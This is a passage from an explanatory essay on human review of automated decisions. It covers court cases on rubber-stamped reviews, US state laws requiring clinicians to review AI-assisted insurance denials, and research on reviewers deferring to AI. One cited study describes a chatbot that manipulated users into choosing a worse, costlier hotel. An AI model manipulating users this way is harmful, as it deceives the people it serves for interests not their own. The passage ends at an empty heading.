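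Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so an ambiguous review time or override rate won't protect an organisation that has no other record of its reviews. In an Amsterdam case, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that a specialist team reviewed each case and that at least two of its members had to agree. A district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement amounted to much more than a purely symbolic act. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision.

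The appeal court reached this conclusion without data on review times or override rates. Uber could probably have strengthened its defence with records of what its employees read in each driver's file, how long they took and how often they cleared drivers the software had flagged. Even approval by two people is poor evidence of review if neither examines the decision.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice also made default approval riskier for the companies that supply the software. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A regulator could use override rates to show how strongly a lender relies on a score, but here too a high agreement rate might only mean that the lender would have made the same decision without it.

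In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rule with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must now consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case, and could in theory use this power to set a minimum review time.

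The Act also weakens one motive for pretending that a person decides, because UK organisations may now make many solely automated decisions that the old rule restricted, if they provide the required safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations that automate must still offer human intervention to people who ask for it, and the staff who provide it can have quotas too. The quality of the first review remains decisive where the law still restricts automation, or where an agency denies that its tool makes decisions, as the Home Office does with IPIC.

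### Lawyers who signed lawsuits in seconds

American courts have examined seconds per case most directly in debt collection, where firms file lawsuits in bulk and a lawyer signs each one. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this rule to mass letters that carried the printed signature of a lawyer who hadn't reviewed the debtors' files. Courts have since asked whether the lawyer was *meaningfully involved*.

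The key evidence in *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler* (2014) was a review that lasted about four seconds. Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, had sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt. Its lawyer, Ralph Gulko, spent those four seconds on the complaint against Bock, one of 673 he reviewed that day. At four seconds each, all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes.

The firm pointed to earlier work by its software and non-lawyer employees. That work could catch a wrong address or an old debt, but it couldn't replace the judgment that a lawyer's signature implies. Judge Kevin McNulty ruled for Bock. Four seconds fell below any plausible minimum, so he didn't need to decide how many would have been enough.

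An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2016 and told McNulty to consider whether Bock had suffered the kind of concrete injury that lets a person sue in federal court, a requirement the Supreme Court had stressed a few months earlier. In 2017 McNulty found that Bock had, and reinstated his decision. The Supreme Court tightened the requirement again in 2021, so a plaintiff with the same evidence might now have more trouble suing in federal court.

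The law forbids giving the false impression that a lawyer has considered the case, so evidence of how long the review took can be enough, and Bock didn't have to prove that the complaint contained an error. Someone who claims they lost money or medical care because of a hurried review also has to show that a proper review would have changed the result, which they can't do with a four-second average.

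The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used case volume as well as time as evidence. In 2014 it sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm it called a lawsuit mill, alleging that one of the firm's lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. If he worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, he had less than two minutes for each. The firm agreed to pay $3.1 million under an order that ended the case.

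In April 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settled with the law firm Pressler and Pressler. The bureau found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. An automated system and support staff had selected the people to sue. The firm and two of its partners agreed to pay $1 million, and the order required them to review documents specific to each debt before filing. Settlements like this one show what the bureau believed it could prove, but no judge tested the evidence at trial.

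The bureau lost when it did go to trial over collection letters. It argued that Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm, misled debtors by writing on its letterhead when lawyers generally hadn't reviewed the individual accounts. In 2018 a federal judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved because they had designed the process, vetted the clients and supervised the work. By this reasoning, a lawyer can spend no time on a particular account and still be involved enough to send a letter about it. The decision may be consistent with the one in Bock's case, because a demand letter commits the sender to less than a lawsuit does.

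In 2019, the bureau tried to define adequate review by proposing to protect lawyers from liability over court filings if they had personally reviewed the supporting information and reached their own conclusion about the claim. It dropped the proposal from its final rules the next year, so collection firms know that four seconds is too short but have no official minimum time for a review.

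## Laws requiring a clinician to review each denial

Several US states let a health insurer refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another licensed clinician makes the decision. These laws specify what the reviewer must consider in more detail than the debt-collection rules do. But they generally set no minimum time for a review, so an insurer can assign a qualified reviewer and still give her too little time to assess the case properly.

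### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025, and several later laws share much of its wording. It governs utilization review, in which an insurer assesses whether care is medically necessary, and applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" the insurer uses in that review.

Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", can decide that care isn't necessary. Existing law already gave such decisions to clinicians, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. When ProPublica described Cigna's batch denials in 2023, Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds complied with state law.

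SB 1120 added a requirement that the clinician decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

The software itself "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. It also may not base its output "solely on a group dataset", such as the average nursing-home stay after a broken leg. This second restriction looks easy to satisfy, because a program that looks up the patient's age and diagnosis before applying a group average has used some individual information.

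Insurers must describe the software and its oversight in written policies, which anyone can request. When they refuse care, they must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. A reviewer who signs denials without reading them may therefore get a call from a doctor who knows the patient.

Two state departments can inspect the software. The Department of Managed Health Care also checks insurers' compliance during periodic on-site surveys, and its director can impose penalties "for each failure". A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

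### How nine other states differ

The shortest of these laws is the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial and "exercise independent medical judgment". The director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier version, summarised by the Arizona House of Representatives, banned the use of artificial intelligence to deny claims, but the enacted text does not mention AI, so it covers recommendations from a nurse or a contractor as well as those from software. Utah adopted a similar standard in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

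Other states restrict how much an insurer can rely on software. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) doesn't allow an AI-based algorithm to be the "sole basis" for denying care. Iowa's *H.F. 2635* uses the same phrase but lets an algorithm do the initial review. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) prohibits denials based "solely on the output" of an AI system without "human review and approval".

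Maryland's *House Bill 820* (2025) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care. Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) both prohibits AI from being the "sole means" of denying care and requires a clinician to review the same three things as in California. Georgia's *S. B. 444* prohibits software from issuing a denial until a person has conducted a review in which "a clinical peer participates".

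The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires the clinician who makes the decision to be "competent to evaluate" the software's conclusion. Read literally, this means the clinician must be able to evaluate the conclusion but does not have to do so, although insurers must separately base their decisions on the patient's history.

| State | In force from | Limit on software | Clinician's part in a denial | Disclosure and audit |
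|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2025 | May not deny care | Reviews recommendation, history and circumstances | Written policies; state can inspect the software |
| Maryland | 1 October 2025 | May not deny care | Governed by an existing law | Quarterly reports on software use; state can inspect it |
| Nebraska | 1 January 2026 | Not the sole basis | Makes the decision | Public notice of AI use; state can audit at any time |
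| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Not the sole means | Reviews recommendation, history and circumstances | AI-aided share of denials reported; policies open to audit |
| Arizona | 1 July 2026 | Not mentioned | Reviews individually, with independent judgment | None in the act |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | Not the sole basis | Makes the decision | Written reasons; nothing specific to AI |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | May not make the denial | Makes the decision | Disclosure in policies; annual certification |
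| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Not enough without human review | Reviews and approves the denial | Written disclosure to the state; audit logs kept |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | May not supersede clinician's judgment | Participates in the review | No explicit duty to tell patients or providers |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Not the only source relied on | Uses independent judgment | AI use disclosed to the state and on insurer's website |

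The dates for Iowa and Utah come from National Law Review, California's comes from the law firm Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, and the others come from the official texts. Colorado's act needs voters' approval before it can take effect if opponents filed a referendum petition within 90 days of the legislature's adjournment.

### A four-second signature under each standard

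Suppose software recommends refusing a knee scan. The insurer's doctor sees the word "deny" and signs after four seconds without opening the patient's records. Suppose also that she admits this, so nobody disputes what happened.

| Wording | States | Did she breach it? | Insurer's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Independent medical judgment" | Arizona, Utah | Yes | None on these facts |
| "Reviewing and considering" the patient's history | California, Washington | Yes | None on these facts |
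| Not the "sole basis" | Nebraska, Iowa | Probably | Her approval was a second basis |
| "Human review and approval" | Colorado | Probably | Reading the recommendation was a review |
| "A clinical peer participates" | Georgia | Unclear | Signing was participation |

Under Arizona law, the doctor committed a breach because she used no judgment of her own and relied entirely on a recommendation. It would still be a breach if the recommendation to deny had come from a nurse. Under California and Washington law, she committed a breach by not considering the patient's history.

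Nebraska's "sole basis" wording is more open to dispute. The insurer can argue that the decision rested on both the software and a physician's approval. The patient can reply that the software was the whole basis because the physician had no reasons of her own. The patient's reading seems better, since the basis of a decision normally means the grounds for it. But the phrase is weaker protection than a rule requiring the reviewer to think about the case and use independent judgment, because it requires something besides the software's output without specifying how much.

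The Nebraska Legislature set a clearer standard for appeals, requiring a physician to consider "all known clinical aspects" of the care, including the pertinent records. A physician who signed off in four seconds would plainly breach that rule, but it helps only patients who appeal.

Which programs these laws cover also depends on how they define AI. Cigna says its matching software, PxDx, isn't AI. Alabama's definition requires AI to be able to improve through experience, which would exclude a program that only compares codes with a fixed list, while California's would include it. Washington's and Alabama's rules are also limited to prior authorization, so they wouldn't apply to PxDx denials, which come after treatment. Arizona's rule covers both prior authorization and denials after treatment.

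An official at Maryland's insurance regulator has said that an insurer whose doctors rubber-stamp the results of matching software would have difficulty complying with the state's requirements. The remark was an opinion and not a finding against a company, but it suggests that at least one regulator would check whether doctors had actually reviewed the denials they signed.

A longer review can be harder to judge than a four-second one. Suppose the doctor spends a minute reading the software's summary of the records and agrees with its reasoning. She has exercised some judgment, but she has seen only the facts the software selected. California requires her to review the patient's history, but its law doesn't settle whether reading a machine-written summary counts. If the summary leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, she could reason independently and still reach the wrong decision.

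### Quotas, pay and time

The Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Maryland and Nebraska acts don't set a minimum review time, limit how many cases a reviewer handles, or require insurers to record how long the reviewer spent on each case. Neither do California's rules for health plans or the AI clauses in the Georgia, Iowa and Washington laws. The published summaries of Utah's law mention no such rules.

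Nebraska comes closest to regulating production targets. A company that reviews requests for an insurer can't "be compensated based on its volume of denials", and it can't reward or penalise a reviewer for the number of denials she issues or upholds. This would prohibit a $5 bonus for each denial but apparently allow one for each decision. A bonus for each decision also rewards denying if the denial is already drafted and an approval takes ten minutes to justify. Cigna's dashboard, which gave doctors credit for each case whatever they decided, would seem to comply.

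Several of these laws limit how long the insurer can take to decide a request. Washington allows three calendar days, excluding holidays, for a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one. California allows five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious threat. Nebraska allows seven days, or 72 hours for urgent care, and shortens the urgent limit to 48 hours in 2028.

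These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but they also prevent an understaffed insurer from letting the backlog grow. The insurer can comply by hiring more doctors or by having its current doctors spend less time on each review.

Nebraska law gives patients an unusual protection by treating care as authorised if the insurer misses the deadline. An unread file therefore becomes an approval unless someone signs a denial first. This makes understaffing costly for the insurer, but it also gives managers another reason to hurry their reviewers as the deadline approaches.

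### What regulators can see

Many of the audit clauses concern the software. California and Maryland open the tool to inspection, Nebraska lets its insurance department audit the "automated utilization management system", and Washington's commissioner can audit an insurer's policies for using AI. An inspector could find no fault with a program even when the doctor never opened the file. Insurance regulators usually have broader powers to demand records, so they can still examine the reviewer's work, but these clauses don't direct them to do so.

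An act of the Colorado General Assembly requires AI systems to produce and keep "audit logs". It also requires insurers to tell the state about their human oversight, including the reviewer's qualifications and whether a person must approve a denial. The logs could help an investigator if they show when the recommendation appeared and when the doctor signed, but the act doesn't require them to record which documents the doctor opened.

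From 1 October 2026, large insurers in Washington must report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". They must also report average response times in hours, but these times include how long a case waits in the queue.

Washington also collects data on the treatments whose denials insurers most often reversed on appeal. The data don't separate AI-aided denials from others, so they can't be used to compare the two. The commissioner can request more information, however, and could ask for the reversal rate in each group. Those rates would need careful comparison, because insurers may use AI for different kinds of requests from those they handle without it.

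Maryland asks insurers to report quarterly whether software was used in their adverse decisions. The first reports on the revised form were due on 30 January 2026, according to *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* by the compliance firm ResourcePro. Another Maryland law, HB 1563, lets the commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by the conference organiser RISE. A sudden rise could lead an investigator to reviewers who have started confirming the software's denials, but a denial rate that has been high for years would be less likely to attract attention.

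Alabama's paperwork may be the easiest of any state's to satisfy. An insurer's representative can meet the requirements by signing a statement based on "reasonable reliance" on internal policies and outside vendors. The insurance department can still investigate if it has grounds to believe that the insurer ignored patients' histories. For a first violation, it can order corrections. If violations are frequent enough to indicate a general business practice, it can fine the insurer up to $5,000 or suspend or revoke its authority to operate. Cigna expected to save about $2.4 million a year on a single nerve test, so a large insurer would have far more to fear from losing its licence than from the fine.

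These penalties are largely untested because most of the state laws that set them are only months old or not yet in force. Regulators have had the most time to enforce California's law, which lets them ask an insurer specifically what each clinician reviewed before signing a denial.

### The objection about cost and delay

Individual review costs money, which insurers can recover through higher premiums. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 denials costs about $3.3 million, or $33 per denial. Signing each one in four seconds costs about $22,000. Collecting medical records for the longer reviews would widen the gap. For a cheap test, a full review could cost more than the insurer saves by refusing the test, and the insurer might go back to paying without checking.

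Some studies suggest that prior authorization can reduce spending without harming the quality of care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer can argue that slow, expensive reviews put those savings at risk and make patients wait for an answer.

One reply to the argument that these laws cause delays is that they add work mainly to denials. Washington expressly lets algorithms approve requests, so an insurer can approve easy ones at once and keep its doctors for the rest. This fits a survey summarised by the Kansas Legislative Research Department, in which 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance told state regulators they used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, compared with 12% to deny them. The delay argument is also weaker where the law sets a deadline, because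 the insurer then has to hire enough reviewers to meet it or accept the consequences of missing it.

The cost is uncertain. Arizona's legislative budget staff couldn't estimate the effect of HB 2175, according to an Arizona Legislature summary. In *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska, a major insurer, presented that state's new law as a consensus with hospitals and doctors. Its support suggests that the requirements were tolerable, but Nebraska chose the looser "sole basis" standard, so this is weaker evidence of what insurers would accept in a state that required ten minutes per file.

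### Medicare Advantage

State insurance laws generally don't govern Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare in which UnitedHealth used nH Predict. Medicare Advantage insurers instead follow rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

Since January 2024, CMS has required decisions on medical necessity to be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual". Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with appropriate expertise must review the decision. Insurers may use algorithms to help. In guidance from February 2024, CMS gave the example of software that, like nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Insurers can't end that care based on the prediction alone.

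The denial signed in four seconds would be hard to defend under this guidance if the doctor knew nothing about the patient except the prediction. But the federal rule, like the state laws, regulates the grounds for a decision and the reviewer's qualifications. It doesn't prohibit an employer from timing reviewers or expecting their decisions to stay close to the software's.

CMS proposed further AI safeguards in November 2024 but left them out of its final rule for 2026. The agency said it would continue to consider whether more rules were appropriate.

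### Plans that employers fund themselves

Large employers in the United States often pay their workers' medical bills out of their own funds and hire an insurer only to process the claims. About two thirds of workers with employer coverage are in such *self-funded* plans. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), prevents states from regulating these plans as insurance.

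A doctor at one insurer can review two identical requests for a scan under different rules. Arizona's law requires the doctor to exercise independent medical judgment before denying the scan if the patient's employer bought insurance in the state, but it probably doesn't apply if the employer funds its own plan. Federal rules for self-funded plans require the decision-maker to consult a suitable health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial.

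Some state laws explicitly exclude self-funded plans. Illinois passed one in 2026 that covers insurers' use of software to reduce the amount they pay on a claim, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

States may be able to get around part of the problem by regulating the companies that administer the plans. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the US Supreme Court let Arkansas regulate what drug-benefit managers pay pharmacies, even when the managers act for self-funded plans. A proposed ballot initiative filed with the Washington Secretary of State relies on that ruling to justify rules for administrators. Whether this argument extends to clinical review is uncertain. The Arkansas law concerned prices, while a rule about who may refuse treatment comes closer to regulating how a plan decides its benefits, which ERISA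 protects more strongly.

### WISeR, where contractors share the savings

In January 2026, CMS began piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot extends prior authorization to selected treatments in traditional, government-run Medicare, including skin substitutes for wounds and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Traditional Medicare had previously required prior authorization for few services.

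CMS hired technology companies to assess the requests. The companies can use AI, but only a licensed clinician can decide to recommend against payment. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their refusals prevent, and adjusts that share for measures of quality.

Suppose a contractor receives 10% of the savings, before any adjustment, though CMS's actual percentages may differ. If a treatment costs $8,000, each refusal that stands earns the contractor $800, and an approval earns it nothing. The contractor's clinician may be on a fixed salary and gain nothing personally from refusing. But the contractor decides how many cases she must finish, and its income would rise if she hurried and confirmed the software's refusals. Nebraska's ban on paying reviewers by their volume of denials is aimed at a similar conflict of interest, though it doesn't govern Medicare.

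The quality adjustment could offset this incentive if it penalised wrongful refusals heavily enough. The contractor earns $800 from each refusal, so if CMS detected half of the wrongful ones, the penalty for each one detected would have to be at least $1,600 to cancel the contractor's gain from wrongful refusals.

An advocacy group has reported that a contractor in Washington state approved 47% of requests. This figure is unofficial and needs to be checked against CMS's own data. It also needs a clear definition, because providers can resubmit refused requests. Suppose a contractor approves 47 of 100 initial requests. Doctors then resubmit 40 of the 53 refused requests with the missing records, and the contractor approves 30 of them. The contractor has now approved 77% of the treatments, 55% of the 140 submissions, and 47% of the initial requests.

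CMS could publish all three rates, along with how many refusals each clinician signed and how many hours they spent on them. It could also have clinicians with no financial link to the contractors do a blind second review of a random sample of refusals.

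## Remedies and what they cost

Laws on clinician review mostly let employers decide how many cases a reviewer must finish. Employers that want reviewers to catch errors can give them more time or fewer cases. They can also change what they measure, what reviewers have to write, or what reviewers see first on the screen.

### More time per case

The best estimate of whether extra time is worth its cost comes from patents. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the US patent office was "rationally ignorant". Few patents matter commercially, so he thought it cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the office to examine every application thoroughly. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) redid his calculation with data on 3.9 million applications. They estimated the effects of giving every examiner twice as long and reached the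 opposite conclusion.

| Effect of doubling examination time | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of 7.7 million extra examiner hours | 660 |
| Saving from fewer lawsuits | 491 |
| Saving from fewer challenges before the patent office's own tribunal | 112 |
| Saving from fewer rounds of correspondence with applicants | 301 |
| Total saving | 904 |

The lawsuit figure comes from promotions that cut examiners' hours. Frakes and Wasserman found that applications led to lawsuits about 1.8 times as often when an examiner handled them at GS-14 as when the same examiner had roughly twice the time at GS-7. Reversing that increase would remove 44% of patent lawsuits.

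The estimate therefore assumes that extra hours would reverse the effects of promotion, although promotion also changes pay and supervision. GS-14 examiners handle about 59% of applications, and doubling their hours would return them roughly to the allotment they had at GS-7. Doubling junior examiners' hours would give them more time than any allotment in the data.

The cost is uncertain too. Frakes and Wasserman multiplied salaries by 2.04 to cover benefits, office space and other overheads, and their online appendix also tries multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5. If the cost scales proportionally, those multipliers would put it at about $486 million or $810 million, still below the total saving. But without the $301 million from shorter correspondence, the saving falls to $603 million, less than the central cost estimate of $660 million. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers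 on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, the researchers "heavily discount" the saving from shorter correspondence. However, they did not estimate the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices or blocking competitors, which could easily exceed the shortfall.

Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, doubts that a patent examined for twice as long would fare any better against a million-dollar legal challenge. In the lawsuit data, examiners with more time let through fewer patents that ended up in court, which partly answers his doubt. His other objection, that the office already struggles to recruit and keep good people, is harder to answer. At 1,900 working hours a year, the extra time amounts to about 4,000 full-time examiners, and the legal review site Jotwell puts the present workforce at about 8,000. Jotwell's reviewer, though otherwise favourable, also questions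 whether new examiners would be as good, and recommends trying any change on randomly chosen applications first.

A cheaper version would give the most time back to senior examiners, who lost the most. Frakes and Wasserman suggest this themselves.

Even if the calculations are right, the office or its fee-paying applicants would bear the cost, while much of the saving would go to companies that avoid lawsuits. An insurer has the same reason not to lengthen reviews, because when a longer review correctly approves a scan, the insurer pays for both the doctor's time and the scan. The extra time per case can also disappear if the caseload grows and the office doesn't hire more staff.

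### Changing what managers score

Dropping speed from performance reviews costs much less than hiring. Walgreens did this in October 2022, when it removed "all task-based metrics" from the reviews of its pharmacy staff. Pharmacists check prescriptions rather than a machine's recommendations, but they face the same choice between speed and care. Anderson (2022), in *Walgreens cuts pharmacist performance metrics*, reported that pharmacists could still see clinical and patient-outcome figures. Walgreens wouldn't tell her how the change would affect their daily work.

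A year later, some Walgreens pharmacy staff walked out over their workload. They told USA Today that the company still based each store's quotas on the staff it should have had, and held short-staffed stores accountable for missing them (Word & Brown, *Walgreens Pharmacists Stage Walkout Just Weeks After Similar Action By CVS Staffers*, 2023). An organiser estimated that the walkouts affected more than 300 locations, while the company said no more than a dozen pharmacies had disruptions (Burakoff, *Walgreens pharmacy staffers stage walkouts over work conditions*, 2023). In response to the complaints, Walgreens said it had phased out task-based metrics the year before (The Washington Times, 2023).

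Both sides could be right, because a company can stop scoring individuals and still give a store more prescriptions than its staff can check carefully. Walgreens doesn't appear to have published error rates from before and after the change. Even if it had, the comparison would be hard to interpret because the company was also raising pay and moving some prescription filling to automated centres. California went further in 2021 by banning quotas for pharmacists' licensed duties at chains with 75 or more locations in the state. The ban prevents those chains from setting formal targets, but it doesn't increase the number of pharmacists.

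An employer can instead reward reviewers for the errors they catch. A simple count would encourage them to override anything doubtful, so the employer also has to penalise them for overriding correct recommendations. That requires cases with a known answer, such as seeded test cases.

Rewarding reviewers for overrides would be worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often when they had reason to worry about how they looked to others, and they performed worse. The recommendations were 85% accurate, while the answers people substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Reviewers who know their manager dislikes high agreement rates could make the same mistake.

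Sending reviewers the results of appeals is cheap, and it would have given Debby Day the information she asked Cigna for. A doctor who learns that a patient won an appeal because of a test result on page 12 may look for such results next time. But patients appeal only denials, so she would hear only about mistaken denials and could avoid them by approving more. The employer can correct this by also rechecking a random sample of her approvals and telling her the results.

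### Reasons for both choices, or for neither

An office can make confirming and overriding equally quick to justify by requiring reasons for both or for neither. The table uses the earlier model, in which a reviewer has 120 seconds per case, needs 120 seconds to inspect one, and overrides a tenth of the cases she inspects.

| Rule | Seconds to confirm | Seconds to override | Share of cases she can inspect |
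|---|---|---|---|
| Long form for overrides only | 10 | 600 | 61% |
| One sentence for overrides only | 10 | 40 | 89% |
| One sentence for either choice | 40 | 40 | 67% |
| No reasons | 10 | 10 | 92% |

If a reviewer must write a sentence whether she approves or overrides a decision, she spends 30 seconds writing in every case, including the ones she has no time to inspect. If the quota stays the same, she can inspect hardly any more cases than she could with the long form.

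A reviewer who must give written reasons for confirmations as well as overrides can most easily save time by pasting in a stock sentence, such as "I have reviewed the evidence and agree with the recommendation". This takes two seconds and fits every confirmation, so a supervisor can't tell from the text whether she opened the file. An override still takes longer, because she has to say something about what was wrong, and that is harder to reuse. The office also ends up with a written assurance of review on every case she confirmed without reading. If software drafts the reasons as well as the recommendation, she doesn't have to paste anything.

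Asking for a reason after a random tenth of confirmations would avoid much of this delay. It would add three seconds to the average confirmation, and the reviewer could still inspect 87% of cases. If she were asked which document supports the decision, and only after she had clicked "confirm", she would have to reopen any file she hadn't read. Somebody must also check some of the answers, or she will paste in stock answers here too.

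There is little evidence that requiring people to write a response, by itself, helps them resist bad advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance into choosing a lower-rated and more expensive hotel. They followed its steering 72% of the time. A well-timed warning cut this to 54%. When the same warning required a written response, the figure was 63%, which was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other two. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Resisting a manipulative chatbot also differs from checking a case file, but the result gives little support for longer forms.

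### Making the reviewer think first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly in 75% of the photos. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

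| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation with a forcing device | 27% | 57% |

The three devices more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people caught, though people without any AI caught far more. The devices did about equally well.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that when it was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing device. This loss apparently offset most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. An agency could still accept that trade-off if the software's uncaught errors did more harm than the reviewers' own errors.

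People also found the forcing designs more complex. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and that group trusted and liked them less than the ordinary design. An employer that adopts them could therefore get more complaints from its careful reviewers than from the others.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the user some of the reasoning to do. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing devices did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

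In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who got a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation took 48.5. Accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence, while those with only the tools were about as strict as people working alone. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent recommendations from having this effect. An office that replaced recommendations with such tools, without hiring more reviewers, would decide about 40% fewer cases and might change only which mistakes it makes, not how many.

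Changing the order in which information appears on the screen is cheaper. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of products swayed people more when they came before customers' reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A benefits agency could therefore show its staff the payslips before the software's summary of them.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't fully protect it, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who first made their own estimates still moved about halfway towards the AI's, on average. Moving halfway can be sensible when both estimates are imperfect, but it carries half of any AI error into the final answer.

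Delays can also keep people from seeing good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied decisions about blood transfusions in urgent cases, where the recommendation appeared after a pause. In 103 of 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, people had answered and moved on before it appeared. They did the same in 31 of 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, so people missed good and bad advice at about the same rate.

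A reviewer with a quota has further ways around these devices. She can enter "refuse" as her own first answer without reading the file, then change it if the software disagrees. The log would show an independent judgment on every case. If the screen makes her wait 30 seconds, she can spend them finishing the previous file. A forcing device is unlikely to work unless the employer adds the seconds it takes to the time allowed for each case.

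### Sending people fewer cases

At a hypothetical agency, 20 reviewers receive 2,880 cases a day, which leaves them two and a half minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can properly check at most 480 cases a day, a sixth of the total, however they divide their time.

The agency could choose 480 cases at random each day, have reviewers check them properly, and openly let the software decide the rest. If the software wrongly refuses 5% of cases, the reviewers would find about 24 errors a day. The share of errors caught would fall only if the reviewers' quick glances had been catching some. The agency would also learn how often the software is wrong, and could trace repeated errors to a faulty rule and correct it for everyone. Choosing the riskiest cases instead would probably catch more errors at first, but it would miss mistakes in cases that look routine, so a sensible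 agency would still choose part of the sample at random.

Some offices can reduce the number of cases they receive. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) proposed limiting how many repeat applications an inventor can file for the same invention. Meurer's (2019) discussion of their later work lists "gold plated patents" among the alternatives, which would presumably give some applications a more demanding examination. Companies could pay for that, but a benefits agency could hardly charge poor applicants for a careful review.

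Lemley's argument supports the most radical version, automating the first decision openly and putting the people into appeals. Applicants would know software had refused them and nobody had yet read their file. The agency couldn't blame a reviewer for its software's mistakes, and it would have real examiners available for anyone who objected. Under nominal review, applicants may decide that objecting is pointless because they assume an official has already considered their case.

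One objection to removing hurried reviewers is that applicants lose a safeguard, since even a hurried reviewer catches some errors without the applicant having to do anything. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people. Hurried reviewers correct 15 of the refusals, and 5% of the remaining 85 people appeal and win, so about 19 get their money. Without the reviewers, 19 of the 100 would have to appeal successfully to match that, so being open about the lack of review would have to raise the rate of successful appeals almost fourfold. People who are ill, or who can't read the letter easily, would be the least likely to respond.

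Open automation is therefore better than nominal review only if the first review catches very little or appeals are unusually easy. An agency could make appeals easier by letting people file them with one click, continuing payments until a person decides, and exempting the appeal staff from quotas. It would also have to re-examine some refusals that nobody appealed. For medical care, several US states have already ruled out open automation of denials by requiring a clinician for each one.

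### The harm done by waiting

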